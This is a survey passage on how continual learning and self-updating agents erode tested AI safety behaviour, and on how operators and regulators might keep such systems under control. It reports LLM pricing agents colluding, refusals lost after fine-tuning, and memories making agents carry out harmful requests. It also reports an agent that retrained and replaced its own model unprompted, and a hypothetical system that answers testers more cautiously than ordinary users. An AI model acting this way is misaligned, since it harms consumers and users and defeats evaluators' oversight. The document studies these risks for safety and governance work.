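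Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their behaviour. They returned a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and resumed the run. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence of strategic behaviour than the price pattern alone, because it shows that reasoning about a rival's reaction helped cause the high prices.

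In the August 2026 version, the results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms. Testing different algorithms matters because, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms have different models, instructions and information. It is uncertain how much collusion would remain with all these differences at once.

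Firms can avoid competition by dividing a market as well as by setting prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to sell. The models had persistent memory but couldn't communicate directly. They divided the market, with each firm concentrating on different products.

### What adapting to an opponent requires

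None of these learners needed new permissions or acquired a wider aim. Hedge picks from a fixed list, the detector only moves its mean, and Calvano and colleagues' algorithms had the same 15 prices throughout. Each pricing algorithm still maximised its own firm's profit, as its designers had asked, and high prices turned out to be one way to do that. A service can therefore learn to harm people without any change to its task or permissions after release.

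A service that adapts to an opponent takes some account of the future if the opponent reacts, but it doesn't have to plan. A learner that updates in batches observes how its opponent responds without having a model of it. Q-learning goes a little further by including later profits in its estimates. A developer can limit this by giving future profits less weight or the algorithm less memory, as Calvano and colleagues did. These limits aren't reliable, however, since Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners sometimes gave up immediate reward for later benefits even when trained only on immediate reward.

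A service needs new tools when every available response is bad. If spammers hide their text in pictures and neither of the filter's rules can read pictures, Hedge will do about as well as the better of two useless rules. Its regret will still be low, because regret only compares the learner with the choices it already has. Somebody has to add a rule that reads pictures. The developers could build and test one for the next release, or they could let the service write its own rules and try them on live messages. The second option would be faster, but it would expand what the service is allowed to do. Facing an opponent makes that expansion more attractive, but the developers still decide whether to allow it.

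Language models blur this distinction, because a filter built on a general model may already be able to write a new rule, and changing its permissions could be enough to let it do so. Similarly, Fish and colleagues' pricing models could already reason about price wars before they faced any competitors, so freezing their weights would not remove that ability.

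## Whether updates change the behaviour that testing established

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, and evaluators check how reliably it refuses. Later updates can erase this behaviour, as they can any other skill, even when nobody intends it. Most researchers measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out.

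### Losing refusals by training on harmless data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of refusals as a form of catastrophic forgetting. They trained three open models, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, each on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, film reviews or Python code. In some runs this material was all harmless, while in others 10% of it was harmful requests with harmful answers.

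The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with six methods from continual learning. Dark experience replay, A-GEM and refresh learning all keep a small store of safety examples. Dark experience replay trains on these examples and keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones. A-GEM corrects any weight change that would make the model worse on them, and refresh learning adds a brief unlearning step to ordinary replay. Elastic weight consolidation holds important weights in place. Learning without forgetting, a kind of distillation, keeps the model's internal activity close to that of the safe version. MagMax merges the weight changes from safety training and the new task after training.

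These are the attack success rates for LLaMA2-7B, in percent:

| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code | Maths, 10% harmful | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
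| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | – | – | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |

After ordinary training on harmless mathematics, the model carried out two-thirds of the harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues report that the rates were lower before this training, but they plot them without giving figures. Dark experience replay prevented nearly all of the damage with few safety examples. After training on the poisoned mathematics data, the model carried out 2.3% of harmful requests when replay used 250 safety examples, and 3.5% when it used 50.

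The model protected by dark experience replay scored lower on mathematics, at 22.0% compared with 24.8% without it. After training on poisoned data, it also refused between 9 and 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% for the ordinary model, which refused almost nothing. Learning without forgetting caused fewer needless refusals, but its attack success rate jumped to 55.6% when the harmful share of the mathematics data rose to 20%. The table lists identical rates for this method on clean and poisoned data in all three tasks, which may be a reporting error.

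In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closer to the situation of a service that keeps learning by training three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B started with attack success rates of 2.1% and 3.2%, but averaged 36.7% and 44.2% over the four stages of ordinary fine-tuning. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 16.6%. Some of the increase may be a side effect of making the models less prone to excessive refusals, which was the researchers' reason for putting the general instructions first.

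Bach and colleagues also tested which examples raise the attack success rate most. For each example, they calculated the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly training on that example would change the model's weights. Training Qwen2.5 on 3,000 of the general instructions raised its attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4% when the examples had the largest gradients, but only to 5.8% when they had middling ones. The large gradients came mostly from examples with very short answers, averaging about 12 tokens. The original model would have written much longer answers, so learning to be brief required large changes to its weights.

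Their method therefore trains only on the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. It lowered the average rates over the four stages to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, 18.3% for LLaMA and 6.0% for Qwen3, but the rates for Qwen2.5 and LLaMA were still about five times their starting values. The method needs no safety examples but takes about 51% more computation. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

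The results of the two studies partly conflict. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, the film reviews did the least damage, even though the model only had to label each sentence as positive or negative. If short answers were the main problem, the reviews should have done a lot of damage. In both studies, elastic weight consolidation was unreliable for this purpose. In Bach and colleagues' tests, it halved the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 but barely changed the rate for LLaMA, and on a second, more varied set of attacks LLaMA did slightly worse with it than without it.

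### From fine-tuning to continuous updates

The two studies show that developers can't assume a model will still refuse harmful requests after an update, even if they have checked that the new data are harmless. In both, researchers trained a model once on a prepared dataset, so the results don't show how quickly a service receiving small, frequent updates would stop refusing such requests.

Erosion may be slower in practice. The models had at most 8 billion weights and learned to copy prepared answers, whereas Cursor trains its models on their own answers, which seems to cause less forgetting. A company can also include safety training in every update. But a service might go through hundreds of updates a year instead of four. Bach and colleagues draw on earlier research in which small random changes to a model's weights barely affected its safety until they reached a boundary, where safety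 collapsed. If ordinary updates work the same way, a long series of them could appear harmless until one crosses the boundary.

### Systems that change their own memory, tools and workflow

A service can also lose tested behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve* for cases where a system improves itself and becomes harmful in some unintended way. They studied self-evolving agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools and learn from the results. Such a system can change its weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

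To study updates to weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on problems the models wrote themselves. All of the models became less safe, even when the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In one experiment, the researchers tested the models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually.

In the memory experiment, a coding system built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software bugs three times and saved summaries of the strategies it used. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code and carried out 0.6%. With the summaries in its context, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

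In another test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories in which a harmful shortcut, such as reassuring a patient who needed urgent care, had earned good ratings from customers. Seven leading models took the shortcut in 72% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Because the memories were written by hand, this shows that models will follow a bad lesson but not how often they would learn one. A smaller simulation addressed that question by letting a customer service system build up its own memories over 100 conversations. It behaved well until between the 50th and 60th conversations, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, it began giving refunds much too readily.

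To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave eight models pairs of similar tasks. The model could write a tool during the first task, and reusing it carelessly on the second would create a security risk. The models acted unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time on average, and the worst model did so 76% of the time. This result is less informative about updating than the memory results, because models also write insecure code when they have no old tools to reuse.

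An automatic optimiser improved a system's performance on ordinary programming problems by changing its workflow so that it wrote three solutions and combined them. The system's refusal rate for malicious code requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed solutions, so it tended to select working malware over a harmless imitation when the attempts included both.

### Later experiments on self-evolving agents

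Later studies have mostly confirmed the memory result. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories gathered only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Attack success rates rose for every model on all three safety tests. On one test of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

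Long prompts can make models less reliable whatever they contain, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the memories describe how to complete tasks but never when to stop. However, in up to 39% of the cases where a model became unsafe, depending on the model and test, the memories had mainly helped it produce output in the right format. The model had apparently been willing to carry out the request before but had lacked only the skill.

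Adding memories of refusals largely prevented the increase, but it also made the models less successful at harmless tasks. Replay had the same side effect in Alssum and colleagues' study.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of personal assistants that differed only in whether they could update themselves. The assistants had access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each pair, the self-updating assistant first worked on ordinary tasks and could revise its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switched off updating and gave both assistants new tasks, all of which they could complete safely.

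The self-updating assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while their partners failed none. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for tasks that the updated assistant would fail and its partner would not. Across all the tasks tried during the search, the self-updating assistants failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and their partners failed 833 times (24%). Even this gap may be too large, since the search kept revising tasks to make only the updated assistant fail. Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested, also served as the judge.

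Updating made the assistants more useful. In the 720 tests, they completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their partners. Tools caused the most safety failures. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked, so the assistant exposed them by default whenever it reused the tool.

Researchers have begun to include misevolution in broader safety assessments. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests of memory in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with tests of reused tools. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it without being told to.

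Small losses could also add up over many updates. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if each update makes a system 1% less likely to follow its safety rules, 50 updates leave

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

of the original level, a loss of about 40%. This is an illustration, and the experiments show less regular patterns. Shao and colleagues' self-trained models declined gradually, but their customer service system changed suddenly after a single event. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, most of the increase in attack success came early and then levelled off, though it continued in some runs of more than 800 steps.

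### Three ways that goals might change

A model can refuse less often without its goals having changed. It may have lost the habit of refusing, or its memories may have strengthened its habit of finishing whatever someone asks for. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning during use could also change a model's goals, in three main ways.

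The first is learning from work that nobody has selected for safety. Developers choose the tasks in a model's original training and can remove any that reward bad behaviour, but a model that learns on the job is rewarded for doing well at whatever job it has. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales.

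There is good evidence that rewards from use can change behaviour in unwanted ways. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate simulated users, Composer learned to put off risky edits, and user ratings may have contributed to the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. The further claim that a model would develop a lasting goal and pursue it in other settings still rests mostly on argument. The essay's supporting evidence is that fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, for reasons researchers don't understand well.

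The second route is reflection. Richard Ngo calls it value systematization when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people, for example, start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare. A model might do something similar when goals such as being helpful and avoiding harm conflict, or when it meets a situation its developers never considered. Developers may encourage this reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the company hopes the model will examine its values and come to endorse them.

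A model with memory could save any conclusion it reached this way and act on it in later conversations. This follows from how memory works, but researchers dispute whether models would revise their most basic goals. A system can think about how to do a task without asking whether the task is worth doing, but the essay argues that planning often involves questioning smaller goals and that this habit could extend to larger ones. It acknowledges that several other researchers disagree, and its examples of reorganised values come from human philosophy, not from experiments on models.

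The third route is the spread of goals between copies of a model. If many copies share a memory or receive the same weight updates, a goal that one copy acquires can reach the others. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that some goals would spread more easily than others, because a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on, unlike a copy that only wants to finish today's task.

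Chatbot personas have already spread indirectly, with human help. Adele Lopez documented personas that persuaded users to post prompts online so that other people could call up the same persona. Copies of coding assistants that work on the same project already share instruction files, so they have a direct channel, but the essay gives no example of a harmful goal spreading this way. The essay does suggest that the three routes could combine if one copy picked up a bad tendency at work, turned it into a general goal through reflection and passed it on to other copies.

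### Updates that people can limit, read and reverse

All of these risks depend on what kind of updates a service makes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* draws two distinctions, both matters of degree. Updates are bounded if they can't take the system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and unbounded if they can. They are readable if people can see what the system has learned, as with notes in a text file, and opaque if they can't, as with most weight changes. The essay's main concern is updates that are both unbounded and opaque. It says companies are somewhat unlikely to release systems that update this way to the public, but competition from open models could push them to, or they might use such systems internally for difficult research.

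It isn't obvious how to set a useful bound. Bach and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from the original's output probabilities, but this hardly helped. Qwen2.5's attack success rate was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it, and Qwen3's was slightly higher with it. Keeping the weight changes very small, as Liu and colleagues did, gives no guarantee either. But learning without forgetting, which limits changes in the model's internal activity, worked well in Alssum and colleagues' tests as long as no more than 10% of the data was harmful.

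Readable updates are easier to check, and some of the failures in these experiments would have been easy to spot. For example, a reviewer could have read a note linking refunds to high ratings and deleted it. But reviewing memories one at a time would not have caught the problem Zhao and colleagues found, because each memory was harmless on its own and the risk increased as the models retrieved more of them.

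Reading a model's reasoning can also help detect harmful outputs. Das and colleagues built a monitor that looked for unresolved risks in Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memories but only 55% of those that came from tools, where the fault was often in the tool's code and the reasoning looked normal.

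Learning in use could also make a service safer. If a model behaves badly in a situation its developers didn't foresee, they could correct it within hours instead of waiting for the next release. According to the essay, this should work better than adding another line to the model's instructions, though a method that teaches new skills well may not teach good behaviour equally well. The essay also suggests that a system that remembers its past actions could explain them more accurately, if it is honest.

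So far, preventing damage to a system has worked better than repairing it. Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models additional safety training, which raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling the coding system to treat its memories as references, not rules, reduced its attack success rate from 20.6% to 13.1%, compared with 0.6% before it had any memories. Deleting the memories would have restored the original behaviour but also removed everything useful the system had learned.

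## Whether a system that keeps changing can be tested

In the experiments on refusals and memories, researchers found the damage by switching off the updates and testing the changed system. The operator of a live service would have to do this repeatedly, because each update replaces the version that was tested. Some researchers consider this the main drawback of learning in use, whether or not the service has become an agent, since even a spam filter with no goals can change enough that its test results no longer describe it.

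### How test results expire

Fazl Barez argues in the CodeBot essay, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that an evaluation of a system that keeps learning has a half-life. When a government institute tests a frozen model, its report is useful because customers then get the same model. If CodeBot learns from its users, customers get a long series of different models, and the report gradually stops describing the one in use.

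This can happen without any attack. Security researchers may discuss software vulnerabilities with CodeBot for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users, most with a legitimate purpose, may object when CodeBot refuses a request. If it learns from their satisfaction, it will refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary requests.

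Barez gives no figure for the half-life that a tester could plan around. The term also suggests a steady decline, but a system can change suddenly, as Shao and colleagues' customer service system did after a single refund.

Tests of frozen systems are imperfect too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that current tests can't rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do. The results for a frozen CodeBot can also go out of date if people start making different requests. If CodeBot learns, its answers to the same requests change as well.

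### How many tests each update needs

An operator could avoid the problem by testing every new version, if that were cheap enough. Suppose CodeBot gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of requests. The chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

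A service that updates one shared model every two hours goes through 12 versions a day. At 30,000 tests per version, that is 360,000 tests a day. This is less than 0.1% of the 400 million requests that Cursor's Tab handles daily, so generating the answers would be affordable. Marking them is harder, because at a minute per answer it would take 750 people working eight-hour days. An automatic judge could do most of this work. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have about 360 flagged answers a day to check.

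If a million users each have a copy that updates separately every two hours, running 30,000 tests on each version would take 360 billion tests a day, or 900 times Tab's traffic. Each version would then serve one person for two hours. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. At 30,000 tests per version, those 500 models would need 21.6 billion tests a day.

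Even these numbers are optimistic. They cover only the overall failure rate, and a tester who wanted a separate limit for each of 200 kinds of request would need 6 million tests per version. An update with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 also has a 5% chance of passing, so a service that tried 12 such updates a day would let through about four a week. Finally, the limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

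Researchers in traditional online learning can reasonably reply that they can test a learner thoroughly after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this works when a system learns well-defined tasks one after another, but they think it fails for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user, because there are too many tasks and versions to test.

This seems right for a personal assistant with its own weights, but the reply is more convincing for a bounded service with one shared state. Lyft's system can only change its estimates of what drivers will earn, so software could check every estimate after each update. Composer is somewhere in between. Cursor has only one current version to test, but Composer can write almost any kind of code, so a test suite covers only a small sample of what it might do.

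### Simulated use, pauses and forecasts

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating a system's behavioural trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns. They want to know which kinds of behaviour the system could develop, and how likely a particular copy is to develop them.

Testing starts before release, in a simulated environment called a trajectory elicitation sandbox. Evaluators run many copies of the system through long series of sessions, and each copy learns as it would in real use. For CodeBot, evaluators might run some copies through a script that gradually wears down their refusals. Others might work with simulated programmers who react to their suggestions, since a fixed script can't reproduce a feedback loop. A third group might choose their own next steps, such as which tool to run.

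At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning, test each copy's capabilities and tendencies, and then resume learning. The pause prevents the system from learning from the tests. Otherwise, a system that takes the same tests repeatedly may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. Pausing doesn't completely prevent this, because developers who keep only the updates that pass a fixed test are still selecting for good scores on that test. Using new questions each time would help.

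The evaluators then use the recorded trajectories to train a predictive monitor. Each training example combines a copy's state, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour measured afterwards. Once the service is in use, the monitor uses a live copy's state and incoming requests to forecast how the copy will behave later, and estimates how uncertain the forecast is. If the monitor predicts that one company's CodeBot will soon start writing malware on request, the operator can pause that copy and test it. Most of the other copies wouldn't need a full test, so the method avoids billions of tests a day.

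Researchers already pause a system's learning to test it, as Das and colleagues did with their personal assistants. Pacchiardi and colleagues give an example of forecasting, in which Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence accumulated in its context. That example covers learning within one session, and Pacchiardi and colleagues give no comparable example for a system that changes its weights.

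The simulation also has to be long enough. An evaluator who watched only the first 50 conversations of Shao and colleagues' customer service system would have approved it.

### Sensitivity to small differences

A monitor can forecast well only if similar copies with similar experience end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. This is why meteorologists can't predict the weather far ahead even though they understand the equations well.

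Suppose the gap between two copies of CodeBot doubles with every update. A gap of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 updates, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If the operator could measure the starting state a thousand times more precisely, the forecast would stay useful for only about ten more updates, which is less than a day at 12 updates a day.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible in learning systems, because updates to memory and weights are complicated and nonlinear. Randomness in the system doesn't remove the problem. Feedback from the environment could make the system either more or less stable, and researchers have found chaos in very simple reinforcement learning systems that interact with their surroundings. Researchers don't yet know how often chaos occurs in commercial services.

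### Multiple end states

A learning system can also have more than one attractor, a lasting pattern of behaviour that it may settle into depending on where it starts and what happens to it. The market website has two, at the self-confirming forecasts of 10 and 20. An evaluator could run a thousand simulations that start with forecasts between 5 and 14, see every one settle at 10, and never discover that 20 was possible.

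In a service, users' reactions can make an attractor harder to leave. For example, a customer service system may learn to give more refunds because users rate them highly. An attacker might deliberately push a system into such a pattern, and the system could stay there long after the attack ended.

Showing that a system has these problems is much easier than ruling them out. If two nearly identical copies rapidly diverge, the system is sensitive to small differences, and if a single run settles somewhere new, the system has another attractor. To rule out both problems, evaluators would have to do so for every state the system could reach, including states that no simulation visited.

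For ordinary use, an operator may be satisfied with a statistical limit. The 3/n rule applies to whole simulated runs as well as single tests. If 3,000 independent runs all end well, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar runs would end badly. With a million separate copies in use, that limit still allows up to 1,000 to end badly. The limit also holds only if simulated users behave like real ones, and it doesn't cover someone who searches for the rare sequence of inputs that causes a bad outcome.

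Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that every general-purpose learning system might have these problems. They argue that evaluators should find out by studying systems that already learn in limited ways, such as chatbots with memory, and that developers should use the results to design systems that are easier to test.

### Updates that stay predictable

One of their design ideas is to use contractive updates. An update rule is contractive if it brings two copies closer together whenever they receive the same experience. Suppose each update shrinks the gap between two copies to 0.9 times its previous size, while differences in their new experience add at most d. Then

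next gap ≤ 0.9 × current gap + d.

If the current gap is below 10d, the gap after the next update is below 9d + d = 10d, so it stays below 10d however many updates follow. A larger gap shrinks towards that limit. If each update instead multiplied the gap by 1.1 and still added up to d, two copies that started identical could be about 1,160d apart after 50 updates.

Contraction would deal with both obstacles, because small differences couldn't keep growing and copies with the same experience would all approach the same behaviour. An evaluator who tested one copy would know roughly how the others behaved if d was small. But the behaviour they all approached could be harmful, so somebody would still have to test it.

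Contraction also makes a system forget. After 44 updates, the effect of a single lesson falls to 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1% of its original size. At 12 updates a day, CodeBot would lose a programmer's correction in less than four days unless the programmer kept repeating it.

A developer must also include users' reactions when checking whether a system is contractive. The market website's update rule is as contractive as possible by itself, since it replaces the old forecast with the latest attendance. Two websites with the same attendance would make the same forecast after one update. But when each website's forecast affects its own attendance with a response of 1.2, the gap between their forecasts grows by 20% each round.

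Other designs limit how long or how freely a system learns. With gated adaptation, a system stops accumulating experience before forecasts become unreliable. If the gap doubles with each update and forecasts fail after 20 updates, the operator could reset each copy after 15, though this would discard what the copy had learned. A circuit breaker pauses or reverses learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable. Developers can also change what the system seeks out. A curious system reaches states that evaluators might otherwise miss, but it is more sensitive to small differences. A system that avoids surprises is more stable but can get trapped in one attractor.

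### Drift limits and separate parts

Barez suggests requiring a service to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it moves too far. In principle, this could greatly reduce the number of tests. Suppose evaluators have shown that CodeBot's failure rate is at most 0.01%, and that, on the same kinds of request, no update shifts more than 0.001% of the total probability from some answers to others. Ten updates can then add at most 0.01% to the failure rate, which raises the limit to 0.02%. The operator could test after every ten updates instead of after each one.

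A limit this strict would prevent most useful learning if it applied to everything CodeBot does. The operator would have to apply it to selected requests, such as requests for malware, and let other answers change more freely. The limit would then protect only the behaviour that somebody had thought to include.

Internal measurements are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tracked changes in the internal activity of a Qwen language model over seven rounds of training. With an add-on memory, drift from the original model on mathematics prompts reached 25% after the first round and grew only to 26% by the seventh. With a method called Shared, it rose from 46% to 97%.

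The amount of drift didn't show whether the model had improved. After seven rounds with the Shared method, the model's error in predicting reference text had fallen from 0.89 to 0.79 on mathematics, where the drift was 97%, and had risen from 0.20 to 0.28 on code, where the drift was only 39%. A limit based on drift alone would have been more likely to block the improvement on mathematics than the decline on code.

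The add-on memory resembles another of Barez's suggestions, to keep safety behaviour in stable components and let separate ones learn. Lin and colleagues showed with sparse updates that separation can protect old knowledge. But protecting the weights behind refusals doesn't guarantee that the whole system will still refuse, because new components also affect the output. Memories alone made Shao and colleagues' coding system much less likely to refuse malware requests.

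Barez hopes researchers will eventually be able to directly check the mechanisms behind a behaviour. If they knew that 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those features after every update and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. Current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests two less demanding checks that might still work. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They can perform about as well as classifiers built from language models with a fraction of the compute, but a probe trained on the original model might stop working if internal activity drifted by 97%. Metamorphic testing checks whether a system treats equivalent situations alike, even when the right answer changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the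 same way by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. Researchers have yet to apply either method to continual learning, and neither is likely to be enough alone.

### Staged release and rollback

Operators can limit the damage from a bad update. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends running regression tests built from past failures before any change to the model, instructions, memory or tools. The operator can then run the new version alongside the current one without using its answers, or give it a small share of real traffic, and automatically withdraw it if it does badly. These checks slow down useful updates, so the survey suggests making them stricter for services with powerful tools and looser for assistants that can only read. A person can also approve each update, but someone who can't interpret the weight changes will mostly rely on the same tests.

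*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a "living" safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, with evidence that the developer renews as the system changes. Part of that evidence compares each version with an earlier one. The developer should also compare each version with the original release, because small declines can add up. If each update may lower the refusal rate for harmful requests by half a percentage point, 40 updates could lower it by 20 points without failing a single comparison with the previous version.

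Rollback has worked before. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. But rollback restores only the model. If CodeBot has written insecure code, that code stays in customers' projects and may return as training data. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that the effects of a failure can also persist in a system's memories, skills and later update procedures. It adds that safety tests become harder to trust if the system that judges the results is changing too.

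These precautions make updates easier to control, but there is little evidence that software can automatically renew the safety approval of a continuously updated system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of systems that predict how an environment will respond to actions, calls the direct evidence "sparse".

### What current rules assume

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act allows for systems that learn after release. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. If such a system keeps learning, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and take measures against any such feedback loops. The article specifically covers biased outputs, so it is less clear how it would apply to a loop that made a service more flattering.

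Under Article 43, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This is fairly easy for a system that adjusts a few known settings, but much harder for a language model that might learn anything its users teach it.

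The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices that use AI. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes a predetermined change control plan. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a manufacturer can include the plan in its first application and later make the authorised changes without submitting another. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says the plan should describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) emphasises that the manufacturer then has to carry out the changes exactly as planned.

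For example, the manufacturer of a program that finds fractures in X-rays could plan to retrain it every three months and release the new version only if it found at least 95% of the fractures in a set of images reserved for testing. The manufacturer has to specify the kind of change and the test in advance, but doesn't have to know what the program will learn. This approach suits a narrow service with a clear measure of success.

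European aviation guidance is more restrictive. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers only models that are "frozen" when the agency approves them and explicitly excludes online learning. The developer can still train a new version, but the guidance offers no route to approval for a model that changes itself in flight.

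EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. The agency's announcement doesn't mention online learning, and covering reinforcement learning doesn't mean allowing it, because reinforcement learning can stop before a system is put into use. EASA's plan for formal rules, set out in *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases them on the second issue. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses.

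Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that parts of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Training computation becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model can gain new ones in use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise warns that continual learning could undermine rules that focus on the model.

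Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer who trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate again. The insurance agent caused the change but knows the least about how to prevent it. Regulators could monitor each customer's copy, which would raise privacy concerns, or they could regulate how developers allow their models to change.
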